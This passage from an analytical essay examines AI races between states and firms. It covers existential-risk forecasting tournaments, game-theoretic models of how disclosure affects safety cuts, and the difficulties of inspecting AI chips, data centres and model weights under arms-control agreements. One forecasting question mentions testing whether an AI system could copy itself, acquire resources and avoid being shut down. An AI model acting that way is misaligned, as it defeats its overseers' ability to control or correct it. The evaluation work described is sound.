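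People who argue about AI risk often continue to disagree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-month tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with an excellent forecasting record) debated threats to humanity. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view when a later result is unlikely to embarrass them, as with forecasts about the end of the century.

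Critics replied that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Most of the skeptics also attended sessions with outside experts on AI risk.

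The Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, a development outside the study. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

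The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might explain the dispute and whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the Institute expected the answer to narrow their gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Much of the disagreement concerned more general beliefs. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species.

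The Institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the study is not evidence of how far apart two governments would be. It also tested the exchange of arguments more than the arrival of new facts. But it gives reason to doubt that two sides will agree on a value of p once each has explained its reasoning to the other. Even the worried group's 20 percent is below the 31 percent at which deadlock ends in the first version of the worked example. If shared control is worth 0.65, the threshold is 10 percent, and the two groups fall on opposite sides of it. Their forecasts did not assume a race, and assuming one would presumably have raised them.

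Other evidence is more encouraging. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI on a popular podcast and found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over morals. Facts could in principle settle such disputes, although the paper did not examine how much people fear a rival country's victory. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent no, and 41 percent that it was complicated. Some of them had run studies together and learned when each side's theory held, which people debating the year 2100 cannot do.

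Forecasts from the Institute's larger panel have also converged somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters repeated their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 after nine months of rapid progress. On a scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them more than halved. But the question was about the size of AI's impact, and people who agree on that can still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

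*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June of that year, defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, which supports the view that racing is dangerous. Yet a government that set p at 10 percent would still be in deadlock when v is 0.3 and shared control is worth 0.5. A credible forecast accepted by both sides could therefore confirm a government's decision to race.

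### What leaders say about coming second

American leaders have often described coming second in AI as intolerable. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That May, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race. In September 2026, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there.

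Chinese leaders have used less combative language. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China must face up to its gaps in AI, redouble its efforts and rely on itself. He also told it that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that it could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Both men treated falling behind as a danger, but neither said in these speeches that an American victory would be worse than a catastrophe.

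Baker and colleagues report that by 2024, lawmakers in the United States and China seemed to be retreating from their more ambitious proposals for regulating large AI systems, each for fear of falling behind the other. One argument in the Chinese debate was that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

Most of these statements concern unilateral restraint. Vance worried that China would not pause if America did, but a state with v at −1 would share that worry and still sign a verified treaty. Trump's confidence that America will stay ahead is a worse sign, because a state that dreads defeat but is sure of winning can prefer the race to any treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which would keep their estimates of p low. According to the paper, they might still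 risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

### "Better dead than red"

People in the West argued about the same choice during the Cold War, when some campaigners for disarmament said "better red than dead" and their opponents reversed the slogan. In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated the choice in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell wanted both sides to disarm, but he thought the West should disarm alone if the Soviet Union refused all reasonable terms. He argued that even worldwide communist rule would be better than human extinction, because tyrannies had always passed and extinction would be permanent.

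Hook replied that the West did not have to choose between surrender and extinction. He argued that Soviet leaders would not force that choice as long as they believed the West would fight, but would have every reason to threaten war if the West announced that it would rather surrender. Both men understood what hydrogen bombs could do, but they disagreed about how bad a Soviet victory would be and whether willingness to risk catastrophe made catastrophe more or less likely.

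People who thought it better to be dead than red could still support arms control. In March 1983, in a speech against a freeze on nuclear weapons, President Reagan told the story of a father who would rather see his young daughters die believing in God than grow up under communism. Reagan said the man's audience had recognised a "profound truth". In December 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each country inspect the other's bases. By then Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union and Reagan's opinion of it had softened, which may be part of why he signed. But Reagan had offered to give up such missiles in November 1981, more than a year before the speech.

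### Bargaining poses and visible accidents

Critics of Reagan's 1981 offer suspected he made it expecting Moscow to refuse. Threats to race regardless of the risk may also be insincere. In the worked example with v at 0.3, a state that privately puts the risk of a race ending in catastrophe at 60 percent would accept a treaty if shared control were worth at least 0.29 to it. If it convinces its rival that it puts the risk at 20 percent, it will seem to need 0.58, and the rival may offer more to get a deal. A government that wants a treaty therefore has good reason to sound as if it does not, and patriotic talk about winning also pleases voters and investors. Washington and Beijing have agreed to keep talking, which is mild evidence that neither is as set on racing as its speeches suggest, although talks require little commitment. A pose can also become a real obstacle if a leader repeats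 that second place means ruin until the public sees any compromise as surrender.

A visible accident could change real preferences as well as stated ones. In the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. One may come fairly soon. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. Some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything far worse occurred. Baker and colleagues see a similar pattern in history, citing the international cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the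 attacks of 11 September 2001.

The Cuban precedent offers only limited hope. Within a year Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed the partial test ban, but both kept adding nuclear weapons. After an AI accident, each government might blame the other's carelessness and decide that winning was even more important, and each could choose which experts to listen to. Their responses would also depend heavily on what they had believed beforehand. An accident that provided evidence as strong as the one described earlier would raise a 20 percent estimate of the risk to 50 percent, enough to make verified restraint more attractive than racing when v is 0.3, but a government that had started at 2 percent would still prefer to race.

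## How knowing a rival's position can raise the danger

Monitoring a rival's AI programme usually reveals much more about how far the programme has got than about how dangerous the technology is. A government that learns its rival is far behind can take its time. But it may instead learn that the two are nearly level, and that doing a little less safety work would put it ahead. Several researchers have built models to find out when each effect is stronger.

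### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

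In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At zero enmity the team does not care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The state in the earlier example that valued its rival's victory at 0.3 has an enmity of 0.7. The model caps enmity at 1, so it leaves out states that would prefer a disaster to losing.

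Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore gives up if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the laggard from overtaking. That level is Δ/e, where Δ is the size of the lead, and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. If Δ is larger than e, the safety level is 1 and the risk is zero.

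With an enmity of 0.7, a leader ahead by 0.07 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which makes the risk of disaster 90 percent. A leader ahead by 0.56 chooses 0.8, which makes the risk 20 percent.

A narrow lead is dangerous because the laggard can overcome it by cutting safety slightly. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.43. Winning would be worth about 0.43 to the laggard, compared with 0.15 if the leader won. The leader would have to cut safety in response, and the laggard would cut again. The cutting stops only when the leader reaches 0.1, where the laggard gets 0.03 whether it wins or loses. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both teams would gain if both took more care.

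### What each team knows

Armstrong and colleagues compare full information with two other cases. In one, no team knows even its own capability. They defend this assumption by arguing that researchers may know what money and talent they have without knowing how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. If one of two teams lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s is μ/(2e).

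In the other case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. When there are two teams, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to 1. Strong teams take more care because they already expect to win.

When μ is no larger than e, the average risk of disaster for two teams is 1 − μ/(2e) if neither team knows either capability, 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if each knows only its own, and 1 − μ/(3e) if both know both. The table gives the risk for three combinations of μ and e, using the paper's other formulas where μ is larger than e.

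| Capability range (μ) and enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.7, e = 0.7 | 50% | 73% | 67% |
| μ = 0.7, e = 1 | 65% | 77% | 77% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.7 | 0% | 24% | 31% |

Total ignorance is the safest case throughout. In the first row, full information is safer than total ignorance only if the lead is more than 0.35, which happens in one race out of four.

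But teams usually know something about their own strength, so the more useful comparison is between the last two columns. In the first row, telling each team about its rival lowers the risk from 73 to 67 percent. In the last row, it raises the risk from 24 to 31 percent. When teams know only their own capability, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak, but when they also know their rival's, the risk can be high as long as the two are close in capability. As the range of capabilities widens, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than pairs of close ones.

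Extra competitors also make full information more dangerous, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. With the values in the first row, five teams that know everything about each other face an 83 percent risk, compared with 67 percent for two teams.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it to themselves otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and therefore to reach agreements that would make the race safer.

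### When luck can beat a small lead

In that model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They keep the choice between safety and performance but let luck help decide the winner. If k<sub>i</sub> and k<sub>j</sub> are the two states' scores, state i wins with probability

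1 / (1 + exp(−m(k<sub>i</sub> − k<sub>j</sub>))).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 raises the chance of winning to 55 percent when m is 2, 65 percent when m is 6 and over 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

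Disclosing capabilities has two opposing effects. Some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, publishing capabilities lowers the risk when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6. This increase may be small, since with these values and no luck, the original formulas put the risk at about 49 percent with or without disclosure.

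Disclosure is safer when luck plays a part in who wins. Without luck, two rivals who know each other's capabilities finish with almost equal scores, so the slightest cut in safety decides the winner. Even a little luck makes such a cut much less tempting. Luck has less effect on a state that cannot see its rival's capability, because that state gains less from a small cut even without luck.

In the second model, a careless loser can also cause harm, since states may run dangerous tests before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this possibility raises the risk in all three information settings, because each state bears the burden of its own precautions while its rival shares the benefit.

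Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed and the United States was spending heavily in secret. It tested a bomb in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and remained uneasy after calculations showed this was improbable. In their interpretation, the race became more dangerous as it became more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would have made it hurry anyway.

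Their example of dangerous publicity is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and given the American satellite programme a low priority. After the launch he raised its priority, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases fit the model, but the authors chose them to illustrate it. A satellite launch also carried little risk of a disaster for anyone else.

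### Does the danger depend on a cliff?

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the race to the bottom to a jump in the payoffs. If the team that puts even slightly more effort into capability is certain to win, a team just behind its rival can gain a large prize by giving up a tiny amount of safety, and the gain always outweighs the loss. If slightly more effort only slightly raises the chance of winning, the gain and the loss are both small, and the team may decide to keep its precautions.

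The post derives a condition under which a team in a two-player race would cut safety, assuming the chances vary smoothly. Cutting safety lowers the chance that the team's AI is safe and raises the team's chance of winning. The proportional fall in the first, divided by the proportional rise in the second, must be less than the share of value the team would lose if its rival won. Suppose two equally careful teams each have a 50 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of building a safe AI if they win, and each values the other's success at 0.3 times its own. Each team would then lose 0.7 of the value if its rival won.

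A team with a 50 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of safety gains from cutting safety work if the cut raises its chance of winning to 55 percent and lowers the chance of safety to 76 percent. The chance of safety falls by a twentieth and the chance of winning rises by a tenth, a ratio of 0.5. If the same cut lowers the chance of safety to 72 percent, the ratio is 1 and the team does better not to make it. Smooth payoffs therefore make the temptation to cut safety work weaker and more dependent on circumstances, but they don't remove it.

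The objection also helps explain why ignorance looked so safe in the first model. A team that does not know its rival's capability cannot tell where the cliff is, so ignorance protects against the danger much as luck does in a more realistic race. When luck already plays a large part, learning a rival's capability removes less protection. A commenter on the post thought that real races mostly lack such cliffs, because nobody knows who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a lot.

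That second reason is stronger for companies than for governments that expect the winner to dominate. It also differs from the change Emery-Xu and colleagues made, because the states in their model have smoother chances of winning but still compete for a single prize. Smooth chances do not guarantee restraint either. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms will race to human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

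A wide gap may not be as safe as the first model suggests. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard that has not caught up holds back from using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Publishing the gap between two bitter rivals could encourage the weaker one to take more risk.

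### Capability, danger and compliance

The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu cover only information about each side's capability. In both, everyone already knows exactly how much a cut in safety adds to the risk of disaster. The models therefore cannot represent a forecast that AI is more dangerous than people think, and their results are no argument against publishing one. They also include no agreement that a side could break, so they cannot show that checking compliance is harmful.

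Inspectors who count chips to check a limit on computing power also learn how close the rivals are. This may do little harm while the agreement holds, because the limit prevents the rivals from sprinting, as they would be tempted to do in a close race. But if the agreement collapses, both sides start racing again knowing how little separates them. This risk to everyone is separate from any harm that inspection may do to the inspected side.

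Rivals in both models also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. Each firm can offer to keep pace with safety research as long as its rival does, and threaten to race if the rival goes faster.

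Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal models become visible to its rival only after a delay. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint at any delay, and when it is high, they can sustain it however long the delay. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough, as in the earlier example of monthly gains. Here knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer, because each firm can tell whether the other has kept to the pace. But this knowledge does not ensure restraint, because mutual racing remains a stable outcome at every delay.

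*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, deals with firms that can stop permanently. If each firm can detect quickly enough that its rival has stopped, both eventually stop. But each would prefer to stop second, so it waits for confirmation that the other has stopped.

### Which case today's race resembles

There is little direct evidence. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest significantly in safety, contrary to what the first model predicts. They take this as a sign that progress is uncertain enough to discourage reckless cuts to safety. This is weak support, since laboratories may also spend on safety to protect their reputations or satisfy customers, and a significant investment may still be too small. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily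 on any single model, including their own.

Fudenberg and Koh note that the models AI firms use internally are often ahead of the ones they have released, so the race is only partly public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will increase secrecy. The size of the American lead is also disputed, despite Trump's confidence in it.

Nobody has measured how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at competitors' beliefs, because states that expect rapid and predictable progress probably also think that a small lead will decide the outcome. In 2023 they called for caution about such expectations, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. The mood among developers has since changed. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced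 AI so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies supported him. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' test, this points towards a more decisive race, in which publishing capabilities is more likely to be harmful. It also suggests that some competitors would welcome restraint, although critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

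*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence of how people behave when they can see a rival's position. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played in pairs as competing companies. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The player who got further won a prize, but unsafe choices added to the chance that the winner would lose everything. After each round, players saw their opponent's choice and how far each of them had got.

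Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks and those in front fewer, but this second pattern depended on what the players had done in the previous round and was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis. Neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses held up, and they found these patterns only afterwards.

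The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to gamble, since only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. In a real AI disaster, the loser would suffer too. Every pair could see the score, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding it would have made players more careful.

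## Why states refuse the inspections that would reassure their rivals

Inspection can harm the state that admits the inspectors, even if that state is complying. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how the base is laid out and guarded. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which a state that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to give a rival a military advantage. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Their puzzle, like Fearon's, is why two states fail to reach a deal when an arms race costs both of them money that a deal would save. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the failure, because a state can let its rival inspect.

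### A model of openness

In the model, an arming state can invest in new weapons, and a monitoring state wants to know whether it is doing so. In each round, the monitoring state either offers terms to settle their dispute or takes costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. After an offer, the arming state chooses whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in weapons.

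A state that is arming can be open with its rival by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or handing over data. If it stays closed, the rival has to rely on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. Openness makes a secret investment easier to detect, but it may also help the rival in a war or an arms race.

Without a deal, the arming state invests and stays closed to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that it stays closed only to deny its rival an advantage in a conflict, not to conceal the investment, which the rival already expects. A state that turns inspectors away may therefore have no violation to hide.

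Some deals need no inspectors. The arming state promises not to invest, stays closed, and receives better terms for as long as its rival detects no cheating. Such a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The inequality compares a cheater's expected loss, on the left, with its expected gain, on the right. δ is the weight on the next round, λ is the chance that one round of investment produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an investment that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding a conflict or a build-up. W is what the arming state can expect once it has the weapon, V is what it can expect if its rival catches and punishes it, and k is the cost of investing.

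Suppose the two states again divide a prize worth 1 in each round and value each round at nine-tenths of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. An arms race would leave the monitoring state with 7 and the arming state with 2, wasting 1. A round of secret investment costs 0.1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, after which the arming state can expect 8. The right side of the condition is then 0.44, and the left side reaches that level when τ is about 43 percent. If satellites and spies detect only 20 percent of investments in each round, the states need inspections to make a deal.

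A deal with inspections must be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough that the monitoring state does not use what it learns to win an arms race or a war. In the example, the arming state could get about 2.5 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. That leaves at most 7.5 for the monitoring state, so the deal fails if inspections raise its expected value of conflict from 7 to more than 7.5.

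The table shows what happens when inspections raise detection above 20 percent but also leak useful information. Leakage is the amount the monitoring state gains, and the arming state loses, in a conflict for every extra 10 percentage points of detection.

| Leakage per 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection that is still secure | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
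| 0 | 43% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 46% | 71% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 50% | 46% | No |
| 0.3 | 55% | 37% | No |

The detection needed rises with leakage because a monitoring state that would do better in a conflict will concede less in exchange for restraint. In the last two rows, inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the monitoring state would be too dangerous for the arming state. More openness resolves doubt about whether the arming state is cheating, but it creates a commitment problem because the monitoring state cannot promise to ignore what it has learned.

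Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections leak nothing, a deal is always possible, no matter how tempting cheating is or how slowly the rival could respond. With perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would be arming in full view, as it would without a deal, so the deal leaves its rival no worse off. This result assumes that a single round of investment achieves little, which may not be true of AI if a few months of work could produce a decisive lead.

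### The record between the world wars

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the need for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors, and they held back spending on large warships until the mid-1930s.

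Armies and air forces were harder to watch. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked limits on both, as they had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and the Admiralty was relying on other countries not to know. The government especially feared that France might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

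Coe and Vaynman's other two cases are Iraq, which obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and the Cold War, in which the Soviet Union refused American overflights in 1955. They calculate that the arms races in all three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure includes every Soviet tank and American bomber, whether or not anyone proposed to limit them, so it does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They conclude only that the trade-off probably explains a substantial portion of all failures to control arms.

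The Anglo-German naval race is hard to explain with their theory. Battleships were about as hard to hide in 1912 as in 1922, so a deal without inspectors should have been possible. Britain and Germany failed to reach one mainly because Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality. The trade-off is therefore one serious obstacle among several.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman's later article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), examines how new technology changes the trade-off. Technology can improve unilateral monitoring, which a state does without its rival's consent. This makes agreements easier, because if a state's satellites already photograph a rival's base, using them to check compliance with a treaty does no extra harm.

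Technology can also change what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, the ability to limit what a monitor collects and to prove that limit to the other side. A host can choose where human inspectors go and confiscate their notes, but it cannot control where they look or what they remember. A fixed camera with a known resolution is easier to accept. The monitoring state may have to explain how a device works to prove that it collects no more than agreed, so old and familiar devices have an advantage over secret new ones.

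Better concealment can help or hinder an agreement. A state can admit inspectors more safely if it can shield secrets unrelated to the agreement, but its rival will demand more intrusive inspections if violations become easier to hide.

Vaynman expects that using AI to monitor agreements will make them less likely overall. AI can search satellite images for missiles faster than people can, but governments keep their systems secret and even the developers cannot fully explain the results. An inspected state would not know which seemingly harmless details an AI system could combine with other data to reveal something important. Some of Vaynman's 2021 evidence that AI makes strange mistakes in recognising images is now dated, but her argument about secrecy does not depend on it.

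Whether a state accepts inspections also depends on the technology being inspected. Daley uses two scales from Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Missiles in silos are easy to tell apart from civilian equipment and have low integration. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many commercial secrets.

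Nuclear power shows that inspection need not fail just because a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but most nuclear plants are separate from other military work, so inspections reveal little about it. By the late 1970s, satellites combined dual use with a greater risk of exposing military secrets. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and because the armed forces and many businesses relied on satellites, inspections could reveal much more than whether a state was complying. American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989.

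For AI, the balance between the benefits and risks of inspection differs for chips, data centres, training runs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

| Object of inspection | Visibility from outside | Can inspectors tell military from civilian use? | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Low once they leave the factory, though few companies make the most advanced ones | No, because the same chip serves both | The size of the country's computing base |
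| Data centres | High, because they need large buildings, power and cooling | Rarely from the outside | Which sites do military or intelligence work, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Training runs | Partial, through power use and network traffic | Only by examining the work itself | A laboratory's methods and the timing of its experiments |
| Model weights | Almost none, because they are files that anyone with access can copy | Often not, since one model can do both kinds of work | The model itself, if inspectors can copy the weights |

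A limit on very large data centres is much easier to monitor than a limit on what models can do. Inspectors could confirm a building's size and power supply without learning much more than satellite images show. To find out whether a model has a forbidden military ability, they would have to test it or examine its weights, which could give away a country's most valuable AI secrets. But a treaty that limits only size and power supply would be relying on indirect signs of capability. Daley points out that better algorithms can get more from a permitted training run, and that a finished model may gain new abilities if it is given more computing power to reason with when it answers.

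Some countries also have more to lose from inspection than others. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where a free press already reports on public affairs and civilian companies own the inspected sites. Private companies own most American AI data centres, but inspecting these sites would be more dangerous if the companies also work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

### Three inspections or seven

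States also have to agree on how much detection is enough, and they cannot settle that by measurement. In the early 1960s, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Khrushchev often said that three visits a year would be enough and any more would amount to spying.

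*Time*'s *world test ban chronology* records that the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew the offer and said that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 Khrushchev again accepted a few inspections, partly because of a misunderstanding. Soviet diplomats thought, after talks with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, that Washington would accept two to four. Dean, who had met them without an interpreter, insisted that he had said eight to ten.

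Better seismology may explain some of the fall in the American demand, to seven inspections a year in February 1963. But American officials with the same instruments also disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* records that when official policy was still ten a year, William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, thought six would be acceptable. In a letter to Khrushchev published in January 1963, President Kennedy called inspections essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress", which suggests that Congress was one of the reasons.

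A country can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's historical work, notes that the technique was real but that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. That uncertainty let opponents of a test ban emphasise how much a state might hide, while supporters emphasised how difficult the deception would be and the consequences of being caught.

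Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic hawks cause so much trouble only because the trade-off usually prevents inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. But the American argument over six, seven or ten inspections suggests that the level of detection a government requires is negotiable, and that opponents of a treaty can keep raising it.

In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), shows that the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. Moscow wanted to settle the number first, but the West wanted to leave it until nearly everything else was settled. A compromise of five might have been possible, but it might not have saved the wider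 ban, because in July Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections. The treaty that the powers signed in August 1963 left out underground tests, so it was the kind of deal without inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe, and Washington at once prepared more underground tests.

### When better analysis reveals more secrets

Daley expects AI to speed up the cycle in which states restrict inspectors for fear of spying, and their rivals, left in doubt, demand more intrusive inspection. He keeps his example modest so that it is plausible. In it, the United States and China must each declare any very large training run in advance and let the other monitor it. Both can continue developing AI, and they gain only some protection against surprise.

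Even this agreement would produce many reports that might each look harmless. Together they could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing hardware is. A rival could combine the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, and analyse them again years later with a better AI system. A cautious government would therefore judge each disclosure by the most a rival might infer from it with a future system, and would disclose less.

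Opponents of an AI agreement could also raise many doubts about it. They could ask how large a secret training run the monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly, or what happens if a company splits one run among several countries. Some of these questions would expose real defects, while others would be attempts to kill the agreement.

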